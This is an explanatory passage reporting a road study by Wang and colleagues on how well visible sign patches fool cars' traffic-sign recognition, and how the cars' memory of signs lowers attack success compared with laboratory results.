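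Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles an hour on sunny afternoons and repeated each test three times. An attack that works half the time would fail all three tests in one case out of eight, so a few of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four of those brands.

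The cars' memory for signs explains part of the gap between laboratory and road results. Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of each car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. Some attacks with full access to the model have published success rates of about 50% to 90%, but these fall to 6.6% or less when the calculation includes this memory.

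These tests used only visible patches on signs, so the low success rate doesn't apply to flickering lamps, scratched lenses or radio signals aimed at a camera. Most of the evidence for those attacks comes from single frames or photographs, as in the older sign studies, so a car's memory could change their results too. Stripes that make a stop sign look like another sign might fail if the car has already stored the correct reading, or succeed with a single bad frame if it hasn't.
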